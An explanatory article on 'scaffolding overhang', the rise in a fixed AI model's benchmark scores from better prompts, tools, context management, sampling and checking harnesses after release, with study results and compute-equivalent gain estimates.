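# Scaffolding overhang: capability gains from better harnesses after a model's release

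## What a scaffolding overhang is

A scaffolding overhang is the difference between what an AI model scores on a test at release and what the same model can score later, after someone has built better software around it. This software, called a harness or scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools and memory that the model works with, the rules for which text reaches it, and the program that calls it repeatedly. Nobody retrains the model between the two scores.

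Developers test new models for dangerous abilities around the time of release, and forecasters draw trend lines through release-day scores. If outside programmers can later raise those scores a lot with better harnesses, the tests understate the risk and the trend lines are too low.

### From a single call to an agent

A language model takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is to follow. A small program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The estimates depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change unless someone trains the model further.

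In a single call, a model takes in text and returns text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or find out whether its answer worked, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The user controls only the input text, or prompt, but even that has a large effect.

A harness turns such calls into an agent. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The harness sends the model the bug report and a list of available commands. The model outputs some reasoning and then a command, perhaps to open a file. The harness, which is ordinary code, recognises the command, opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. The next output might be an edit, and the one after that a command to run the program's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the text so that the model can use it in its next output. This loop of observing, reasoning,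 acting with a tool and reading the result continues until the model outputs a final answer or uses up its allowance of text.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines this kind of agent as a model paired with a harness. The model supplies language understanding, reasoning and proposed actions. The harness determines which observations are available, which actions are allowed, where long-term records are kept, how work is checked and what happens after a failure. The survey divides the harness into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for the context (the text given to the model on each call), the control loop, an interface for actions, a store for records and files, and a layer that verifies results and enforces limits. A programmer can rewrite any of these parts without changing the model's weights.

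### Definition

Write S(M, H, b) for the score of model M under harness H with token budget b, the budget being the amount of text that the model may read and write on one task. Let H₀ be the harness in use at release. The overhang at some later date is then

overhang = max S(M, H, b) − S(M, H₀, b)

where the maximum runs over every harness that anyone has tried by that date, with M and b the same on both sides.

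The simplest harness is a single prompt, and an early experiment with prompts illustrates the definition. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K. In one condition the model had to answer immediately. In the other, the researchers began the answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final number. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* described an automated search for better prompts, which found a longer sentence that did slightly better on the same model.

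| Prompt given to text-davinci-002 | MultiArith (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Longer sentence found by automated search | 82.0 | 43.0 |
| Eight solved examples with written-out reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On MultiArith, the best prompt beats the bare question by 75 points, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of H₀. With the eight plain examples as the starting point, the gain for the same model and the same best prompt is 59 points. The choice can even determine whether there is a gain at all. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of inference, Kojima and colleagues tried two wordings of the request for a final answer. The bare model scored 12.7% with the first and 54.3% with the second, while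 step-by-step prompting scored 54.8% and 52.3%. The step-by-step prompt therefore added 42 points with the first wording and lost two with the second. Much of what looks like latent ability may come from a poorly designed baseline test.

The maximum has a different problem, which is that it covers only the harnesses somebody has tried. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made this point in a heading in a 2020 essay on OpenAI's GPT-3: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A bad result may only mean that the tester wrote a bad prompt. A measured overhang is therefore a lower bound on what the weights could do, and a small one can mean either that the model had little more ability to find or that few people tried other harnesses.

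The budget b has to stay fixed because text costs money, and using more of it often raises the score without any new idea in the harness. Kojima and colleagues also tested PaLM, a large Google model, which solved 43.0% of the GSM8K problems with step-by-step prompting. It solved 70.1% with the same prompt when they had it produce many solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer. Anyone willing to pay for the extra samples could have had those 27 points on the first day, so counting them as an overhang would confuse higher spending with a discovery.

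Step-by-step prompting, however, also makes a model write more than it would if it just gave the answer. So b is best read as a ceiling on what the model can use, not a measure of what it did use. If both prompts fit under the same ceiling, the old one left some of the available tokens unused, and using them is a real improvement in the harness. A higher ceiling doesn't help by itself. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay on the near future of AI by a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only some hundreds of tokens before it got stuck or went off course, and called what models might do with millions a "test-time compute overhang". Closing that gap takes both the tokens and a method for using them, and Aschenbrenner suspected that the method would involve some further training.

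### Other gaps that share the name

In AI forecasting, "overhang" first referred to hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software for them, so one such system would quickly become many. The entry *Computing Overhang* on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, also applies the term to new algorithms that exploit existing computers far more efficiently. A contributor to another discussion there, *Taboo compute overhang*, proposed reserving "compute overhang" for cases where developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. All of these uses concern unused computing power, whereas a scaffolding overhang is unused ability that a particular trained model already has.

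More recently, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defined a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI found that among subscribers on the same paid plan, a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Among people active on its business plan in a given month, 19% had never used the data analysis feature. These people could close the gap by using existing features, whereas closing a scaffolding overhang requires someone to build a new harness. Closing the usage gap also would not raise the best score anyone can get from the model.

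Harness gains are hardest to separate from the effects of changes to the weights, because developers often keep training a model after release and sell it under the same name. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 went from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after its release, and credits further training with the rise. By that account, the higher score came from a model with different weights from the one first released. Other figures mix the two causes. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4 rose from 20% at release to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner attributes this rise to better training, tools and harnesses together, so the harness's share can't be worked out from the total. Some experiments do separate the causes. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses*, an article from July 2026, describes a system in which revising the harness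 alone brought an average gain of 14.5% across three agent benchmarks, and training the model alongside it added 4.7%. Only the 14.5% could count towards a scaffolding overhang, and only if the token budget stayed the same.

### How the idea developed

People noticed the phenomenon almost as soon as they could use GPT-3. Gwern's 2020 essay described writing prompts as a new kind of programming and collected cases where published tests had underestimated the model. Its arithmetic improved a great deal when the numbers had commas in them. Better prompts raised its score on a test of word meanings from below chance to above 70%. Matuschak points out in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* that the step-by-step method came well after GPT-3 was built. The same note includes a remark by Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded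 Anthropic, that a developer can discover some of a model's abilities only by putting it in front of a million people.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the newsletter Import AI that the model had a "capability overhang". He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of its abilities, and that the public would discover them over the coming years. This meant, he wrote, that nobody knew the full range of possible misuse either.

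Within weeks, programmers had released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, simple harnesses in which GPT-4 wrote prompts for itself and worked through a list of subtasks. These harnesses prompted a LessWrong post, *The Agency Overhang*, which appeared by the end of April 2023 and turned Clark's observation into an argument about risk. By "agency" the post means the ability to make complex plans and carry them out, such as running a software company. The post argues that GPT-4 was already superhuman at many short tasks and poor at long ones, but seemed to have some latent planning ability. A harness could draw this out by splitting the work into writing to memory, reading from memory, and judging whether the last step succeeded. Programmers were building these harnesses to accept any model, so each stronger model could go straight into the existing ones. Testing a model without a harness therefore cannot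 establish that it is safe, since a future model might be harmless alone and dangerous inside a good harness. Improving a harness takes programming skill rather than a data centre, so a model that codes well might one day improve its own.

The post says it is unclear how far harnesses could take GPT-4, and it rates the agents of the day far below human programmers. Its definition of overhang is broader than the one above because it includes gains from new training methods as well as from new harnesses. It recommends that developers stop training more powerful models, since each would widen the overhang, and it warns against rushing to build agents. Zvi Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view of the same projects in *On AutoGPT*, where he said it was good that people were already building agents. If latent ability will emerge eventually, there is a case for letting it emerge while models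 are still weak. The post argues that experiments with GPT-4 were already dangerous enough, and that people should have started with older, weaker models under tight security.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner gave the idea its best-known name, "unhobbling". He argued that models have excellent raw abilities but are hobbled in obvious ways, like a person who had to answer every mathematics question with the first thing that came to mind. His remedies include step-by-step prompting, tools, harnesses and longer contexts. They also include training on human feedback and other training after the initial run, which change the weights, so unhobbling is a broader category than the scaffolding overhang. Aschenbrenner made it one of three components in a forecast of AI progress, alongside computing power and better algorithms.

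By 2026, some abilities were also moving from the harness into the model. Guo and colleagues describe a shift towards training models directly in planning, tool use and recovery from errors, for which they had depended on the harness. Outsiders may be able to add less to a model trained this way.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who worry about the overhang usually have three claims in mind, though few state them in one place: the overhang is large, it is hidden from the developer at release, and anyone can obtain it without much money or computing power. *The Agency Overhang* raises all three as possibilities. Each can be false while the others are true. A developer may find a large gain in testing before release, and a gain that surprised everyone may still have taken a skilled team months of work to get. The warning about safety tests depends on the gain being both large and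 hidden, and the worry about people with few resources depends on all three claims.

The weak claim is that some gain usually exists. This is close to true by definition, because the release harness is one of the harnesses people have tried, so the best score can't be lower than the release score. Chance also raises the best score, since the best of fifty noisy results tends to beat the first even if all fifty harnesses are equally good. A gain is therefore evidence about the model only if it is larger than chance would produce and recurs on tasks that the harness's builder did not use for tuning.

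## How a harness changes what a fixed model can do

With fixed weights, a model always gives the same next-token probabilities for the same input text. A harness can therefore raise the model's score only by changing the input, calling the model more often, or acting on the output, for example by running it as a command or discarding it for a better one.

### Tool interfaces

The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The harness can run only calls that match this list. A tool can be as general as a command line or as narrow as an instruction to replace one exact string in a file. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, an early coding harness, with the first evidence that redesigning these tools raises a fixed model's score.

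In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in a harness they built, first with a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, then with only bash, a standard command line. The tests were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports and other issues from software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

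| Model (billions of parameters) | SWE-bench, full tools (%) | SWE-bench, bash only (%) | Terminal-Bench, full tools (%) | Terminal-Bench, bash only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 (30) | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 (120) | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 (550) | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128) | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model did badly with bash because it kept calling tools from its training that were no longer available. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call. The largest Nemotron packed several operations into each command, and on SWE-bench it scored higher at about half the cost. A third of Mistral's bash-only SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited any file, yet on Terminal-Bench it did slightly better without the extra tools, though with only 89 tasks that difference could be chance.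 An interface that suits one model can lower another's score, and a developer who tests a new model in an old harness may underestimate it.

### Feedback from running code

An error message or a failed test, unlike a better prompt, gives the model information that was in neither its weights nor the original question. Even a check that takes little compute can save work. Fan and colleagues' harness scans every edited Python file for syntax errors and undefined names, so the model can fix them before it uses a turn on the full tests.

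*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such checks can matter. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The same model solved 15.5% of the puzzles on its own, 30% with step-by-step prompting, and 57.5% with the full harness. Without the harness's scratchpad, a tool for private notes, it still solved 51.75%. The paper credits most of the gain to dividing the work among specialised roles and to checking candidate answers by running code, but removing the scratchpad can't show how much each contributed.

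Inaccurate tests give a model inaccurate feedback. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that unit tests, which try a program on a set of inputs, are less thorough than the software that checks formal proofs. They can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. A model may also repeat a failing command after receiving a clear error message. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) therefore detects repeated failures and repeated reading without an edit, and responds to each with a fixed intervention. Fan and colleagues' harness inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

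### Context management

Every command and result adds to the history, and a long run eventually produces more text than fits in the context window, the most a model can take in on one call. Unless the harness intervenes, the run stops. With a window of 32,000 tokens, Fan and colleagues lost 79% of their SWE-bench runs this way, and shortening the history raised the success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. With 128,000 tokens, they lost 9% and shortening added less than three points, so most of the benefit came from preventing runs from stopping early.

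A harness can shorten a history in several ways. Truncation drops the oldest messages, even if the model still needs something in them. Elision replaces bulky old tool results with short placeholders. Compaction replaces the history with a summary written by a model. External memory stores the original text elsewhere and gives the model a tool for fetching it. Fan and colleagues offered such a tool in 64 configurations, but the models hardly used it. In 36 configurations the model never called it, and on average the tool made no difference to success.

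Compaction is now common in commercial agents, but it loses a good deal of information. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three, stopped one successful run of each partway, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from there. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. It tended to repeat work until it ran out of steps when the summary left something out, and to stop too early when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that such errors can't be detected from the summary alone, because the text that would expose them is gone.

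The experiment probably exaggerates how much compaction hurts in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues gave the agent only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so it had no spare steps for recovering lost information. Their coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, which no current harness would need to compress. The more useful finding is that later compaction did less harm on coding tasks and more on web research. When compaction came three quarters of the way through a task instead of a quarter, the success rate rose from 64% to 86% on coding and fell from 53% to 35% on web research. A coding agent's progress is in the files it has edited, which survive compaction, whereas a research agent's findings exist only in the history.

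The same distinction explains when to keep a model's reasoning. Many models write private reasoning before each output, and the harness either includes it in later calls (retained reasoning) or strips it out. Stripping it saves tokens, but the model may have to work out its plan again at every step. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that retention added roughly 2–5% on multi-turn tool-use tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains, the largest on deep web search and software engineering. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are retained reasoning and compaction.

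Deleting some of a model's earlier reasoning can work better than keeping all of it. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted about four fifths of the reasoning passages after each step, specifically those that a second model rated most predictable. Over 260 tasks, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the model read a quarter fewer tokens. In a controlled test, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but deleting it after the model had written the relevant code to disk did not. Reasoning is therefore worth keeping until its conclusions are stored elsewhere.

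### Splitting a task into parts

A harness can also divide a task into parts and give each part its own model call, with only the text needed for that part. A mild version is a written plan that the harness adds to every input. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the plan raised the smallest Nemotron's SWE-bench score from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because fewer runs stopped before editing anything. For the two strongest models, it cut costs by about 30% but slightly lowered scores.

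At the other extreme, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness that treated each move of a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle as a separate problem. It sampled several answers for each move and chose one by vote. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made no mistakes. But Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split into separate steps, since the right move depends only on where the disks are now and on a known rule.

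Most work doesn't divide so cleanly among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents under a fixed computing budget. Teams improved on a single agent by as much as 80.8%. But on planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, because coordination used up tokens that the agents needed for the task. Teams whose members worked independently also multiplied errors 17.2 times, because nothing caught one member's mistake before it reached the final answer.

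### Sampling many attempts and selecting one

Because a program picks each token partly at random, the same model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a task and the attempts are independent, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so at least one succeeds 83% of the time. This 83% is called pass@8, or coverage. The harness still has to submit a single answer. If a checker picks a correct answer 90% of the time when at least one attempt is correct, the harness succeeds 0.83 × 0.9 = 75% of the time. That is nearly four times the success rate of a single attempt, but it uses eight times as many tokens.

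In practice nobody knows the 20% in advance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way to estimate pass@k from n attempts at a task, of which c succeed:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 4 successes in 20 attempts and k = 8, the fraction is 12,870 / 125,970, and the estimate is 90%. Putting the observed rate of 4/20 into 1 − (1 − p)⁸ would give 83%. Either estimate can be wrong for a single set of attempts, but over many sets the first averages out to the true value and the second averages too low. This is because coverage rises more slowly as p increases, so an unluckily low success count lowers the second estimate more than a luckily high one raises it.

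The calculations above assume that each attempt has a 20% chance of solving the task at hand. A model could also average 20% on a benchmark by always solving one task in five and never solving the others, and then more attempts would not raise coverage above 20%. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solves an average problem from the MATH set 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. The measured rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma-7B as a second model helps less than one might hope, because it gets stuck on largely the same problems (the two models' solve rates have a correlation of 0.80).

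The checker is the other weak point. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt is then accepted with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the harness submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar shows that N attempts succeed with probability

(tp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which extra attempts don't change. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. With a checker that judges each answer correctly nine times in ten (t = 0.9 and f = 0.1), eight attempts at the same 20% task succeed 63% of the time instead of 75%, and more attempts can't raise the success rate above 69%. "90% accuracy" can therefore describe checkers that produce quite different success rates.

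Measured gaps between coverage and success are often wider than this. On MATH, picking the most common answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct levels off near 43%, while coverage climbs to 98%. Adding more judges may not help, since a third of the wrong answers on one set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for code. A random program from Qwen3-30B passed 66.2% of the time on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 raised the score under perfect selection from 81.1% to 86.3%, but the score with a published checking agent rose only from 73.6% to 73.7%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

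### Checking and repair

A harness can also check the work during a run and have the model redo a bad step. This matters most on long tasks. If a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Suppose a checker catches half of the errors and the model retries each of those steps once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.974, and the model completes the whole task about 59% of the time.

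Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this in terms of task length. With constant accuracy p per step and no repair, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 13.5 steps at 95% accuracy and 26 at the repaired rate, so a checker that misses half of all errors still nearly doubles the length of task the model can handle.

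These figures are also sensitive to their assumptions. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and gets only half of the retried steps right, the success rate is 47% instead of 59%. If instead the checker rejects one correct step in ten, the rate is 53%. Accuracy may not stay constant either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the history, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reason before answering largely avoided it. For a model that does not reason first, a failed attempt left in the context can cause new failures, so a harness should probably delete it when retrying.

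Many useful harness repairs have little to do with difficult reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had three models study records of their own failed runs and propose changes to their harness. The changes for MiniMax M2.5 made it create required output files earlier and cut off unproductive loops of tool calls. The changes for Qwen3.5 made it check for missing software first and stop exploring endlessly. GLM-5 kept losing its environment settings from one command to the next, so its changes preserved them. All three models improved on all three benchmarks, including on tasks whose records they had not read. But the researchers also used those tasks to choose which changes to keep, so some of the improvement on them may be luck.

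### Why simple loops help strong models

Most of these harnesses are much simpler than the models inside them, so it is a little puzzling that they help so much. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) consider several explanations in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. A harness might correct errors, give the model more steps in which to reason, or add capacity, so that the model and harness together can do a computation the model could not do alone. To test the last explanation, they ran a small model in a harness, recorded the whole process, and trained a "student" model to write out such records by itself. If a student the same size as the original model could match the model in its harness, a model of that size would have room in its weights for the whole procedure.

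The experiments used two toy problems. In the first, the model wrote a Dyck string, a sequence of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The string had 64 brackets of four types. The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, played on a five-by-five grid. One harness, used on both problems, estimated the chance of finishing correctly from the current position and tended to undo steps that lowered it. The other, used only on Sokoban, was A* search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of positions and explores the most promising one first. The model chose which two moves from each position to add to the queue.

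The A* harness solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions. Fine-tuned students of the same size scored far lower, about as well as the original model without a harness. Adding records, training longer and changing the record format barely helped. With larger students, the gap to A* shrank from 65 points to 13, and the largest students outperformed the backtracking harness on Sokoban.

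Gai and colleagues also argue that a student model of the same size can learn a simpler harness, but their results give this little support. The harness deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake. With a perfect checker, it raised accuracy from 94.7% to 99.6% on ordinary strings, which left the student little to learn, and from 65.0% to 87.3% on strings with unusual proportions of brackets. The best student reached 68.0% on the unusual strings, a gain of three points compared with the harness's 22.

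The evidence for extra reasoning steps comes from a separate test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. A model that had learned to write out only some of the steps did far worse alone than in a harness. Once it had learned to write out 19 or 20 of them, it matched the harness alone.

A theorem makes the capacity explanation precise. One example is the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. A model can easily check a single link, so a harness can query it about one link at a time, record the points reached, and solve the problem for N points with at most N² calls. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions, this limits it to problems that constant-depth circuits can solve (a class called TC⁰), even if it writes a short chain of reasoning.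 Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which most theorists believe does not fit inside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every case in one short answer. The proof covers only reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length, and current models write far more than that.

Capacity is the best-supported explanation. Extra reasoning steps also have support, but their effect is hard to separate from capacity because a longer chain of reasoning partly substitutes for a deeper model. The experiments do not isolate the effect of error correction, and in several of them the harness had a perfect checker that the student lacked. Ordinary A* search can solve Sokoban puzzles without a language model, so the Sokoban result partly measures the search algorithm.

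Gai and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment that gave Qwen3-1.7B competition mathematics problems. Their harness collected independent solutions and had the same model combine them in stages, without any checker. The model solved about 31% of the problems in one attempt and 43.6% with the harness, which used 85 calls. A student model of the same size levelled off near 36%, while a student with 4 billion parameters matched the harness. On this evidence, a harness can partly substitute for a larger model. Harnesses added less to QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write proofs. Versions with five to seven calls showed no clear gain over a single call, and only a version with 40 calls showed one.

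## Converting harness gains into training compute

Ten extra points on a set of mathematics problems may be much harder to get than ten extra points on a knowledge test, so scores alone can't show which of two techniques helps a model more. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring both in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it. A gain of 5 means the improved model scores as well as one without the technique trained with five times the compute.

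The paper covers any technique that raises a model's performance after its initial training. These post-training enhancements include harness work and fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training.

### The calculation

Let f(C) be the score of a plain model trained with compute C, assuming that its developer divided the compute as well as possible between a larger model and more training text. The calculation has four steps:

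1. Measure the plain model's score, p = f(C).
2. Add the technique to a model trained with the same compute and measure the new score, q.
3. Find the compute C′ at which a plain model would reach the new score, so that f(C′) = q.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

The third step is the hardest because few published results cover the same model at many sizes. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually looked for a small model that, with the technique, outscored a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain.

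One of their cases is a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier, which was a copy of the model fine-tuned to estimate whether a solution was correct, chose which one to submit. With the verifier, a model with 6.7 billion parameters outscored one with 175 billion that had been fine-tuned on correct answers but had no verifier. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to size, and the larger model had taken about 26 times as much. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore more than 26.

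The verifier's training data came to 7,500 problems × 100 solutions × about 200 tokens, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the original 300 billion. But each problem needs 100 solutions and 100 ratings, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that running the system takes 200 times as much compute as generating a single answer.

When no small model outscored a larger one, they estimated the equivalent compute by fitting a curve. Lightman and colleagues (2023) improved a verifier by training it on human judgements of each reasoning step, which added about 8 points on a mathematics test. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher with the older kind of verifier. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute.

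### The estimates

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

| Type | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (% of original) | Running cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
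| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | >20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1 | 1 |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | >26 on SuperGLUE, a language test | 0 | 5–50 |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | >9 on many tests | 0 | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | >10 on short programming tasks | 0 | 80 |
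| Solution choice | Verifier | >26 on GSM8K | 0.05 | 200 |
| Solution choice | Verifier trained on each reasoning step | about 8 over the older verifier | 0.001 | 1 |
| Data | Cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, >67 on hard mathematics | 10 | 1 |
| Data | InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations and ratings | >3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31 | 1 |

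Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the study, reports in a summary of the same title that some techniques improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at under 1% of the cost. The 1% covers only the extra training, not higher running costs or human labour, which for the step-by-step verifier meant labelling 800,000 reasoning steps. Running costs are a major concern for a company with millions of users but matter little to someone who wants to demonstrate a dangerous ability once.

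The headline result is also weaker evidence about harnesses than it seems. Only three of the estimates concern a frozen model: those for solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and LATS. The first two are prompting methods that fit within an ordinary token budget, but LATS does not. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 on the programming tasks by using about 80 model calls per problem, while GPT-4 had only a basic prompt. The figure of 10 also depends on outside guesses about how much compute OpenAI used for each model.

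Extra attempts can produce a multiple of that size without any improvement in the harness. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller model could sample a million programs per problem and the larger one only a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

### Where the conversion breaks down

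Extra training tends to help with nearly everything, so a technique with a large multiple on one test may be less useful than that much extra training. Toolformer's gain was above 20 on arithmetic but absent on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the improvements AI companies find are often worth 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. The figures in the table are much larger, but most of them describe the tests on which a technique worked best. Researchers tend to publish such tests, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest multiple they could find on each one.

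The conversion also depends on how much plain models improve with more compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds m points to a plain model's score, a technique that adds d points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(d/m), so a small error in m has a large effect. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. Davidson and colleagues estimated m at 15 from the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and got a gain of about 400. The gain would be about 90 if m were 20, and nearly 8,000 if m were 10. They call the estimate very uncertain because it relies on two data points.

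When plain models barely improve with size, the estimated compute multiple becomes very large. One example is Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text and tested on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The gain estimated from a fitted line was 1,700 times the training compute for fine-tuning alone, and 1,200,000 times when the model also submitted the most common of many answers. A direct comparison supports only a gain of more than 67 times, because Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat the largest plain model available, which had 540 billion. Higher figures are extrapolations, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of the fitted values implausible.

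Without step-by-step prompting, the larger of two models scored lower than the smaller one on Aqua, a set of algebra questions. The formula so gave step-by-step prompting a "gain" of 0.05, even though the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

For many agents, no amount of training compute can match the harness, because a plain model of any size cannot do tasks such as playing Minecraft or running a chemistry experiment. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for these agents. METR (2026) describes the same limit in a related measure, how much an agent must spend to reach a fixed score, which is finite only if the agent can reach that score.

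Where plain models do improve, they improve unevenly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of open-weight models on six tests. Before any further training, models with more compute often scored lower than models with less. The best scores after further training followed a much steadier S-shaped curve. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore measured against the less reliable of the two curves. However, some of the unevenness comes from mixing model families, which Davidson and colleagues avoided in all but two of their estimates. The gap between the curves was small on a knowledge test and large on mathematics and instruction-following, so a multiple averaged across tasks would not accurately describe either group.

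The choice of model family can change an estimate several-fold. The figure of 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from PaLM, whose 62-billion-parameter version with the prompt beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it. Google had trained the larger version on too little text for its size, so it was easy to beat. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a newer family and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, all but Aqua. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, where the prompt helps most, so poor training explains only part of the drop. For most tasks, the lower range is probably the better estimate.

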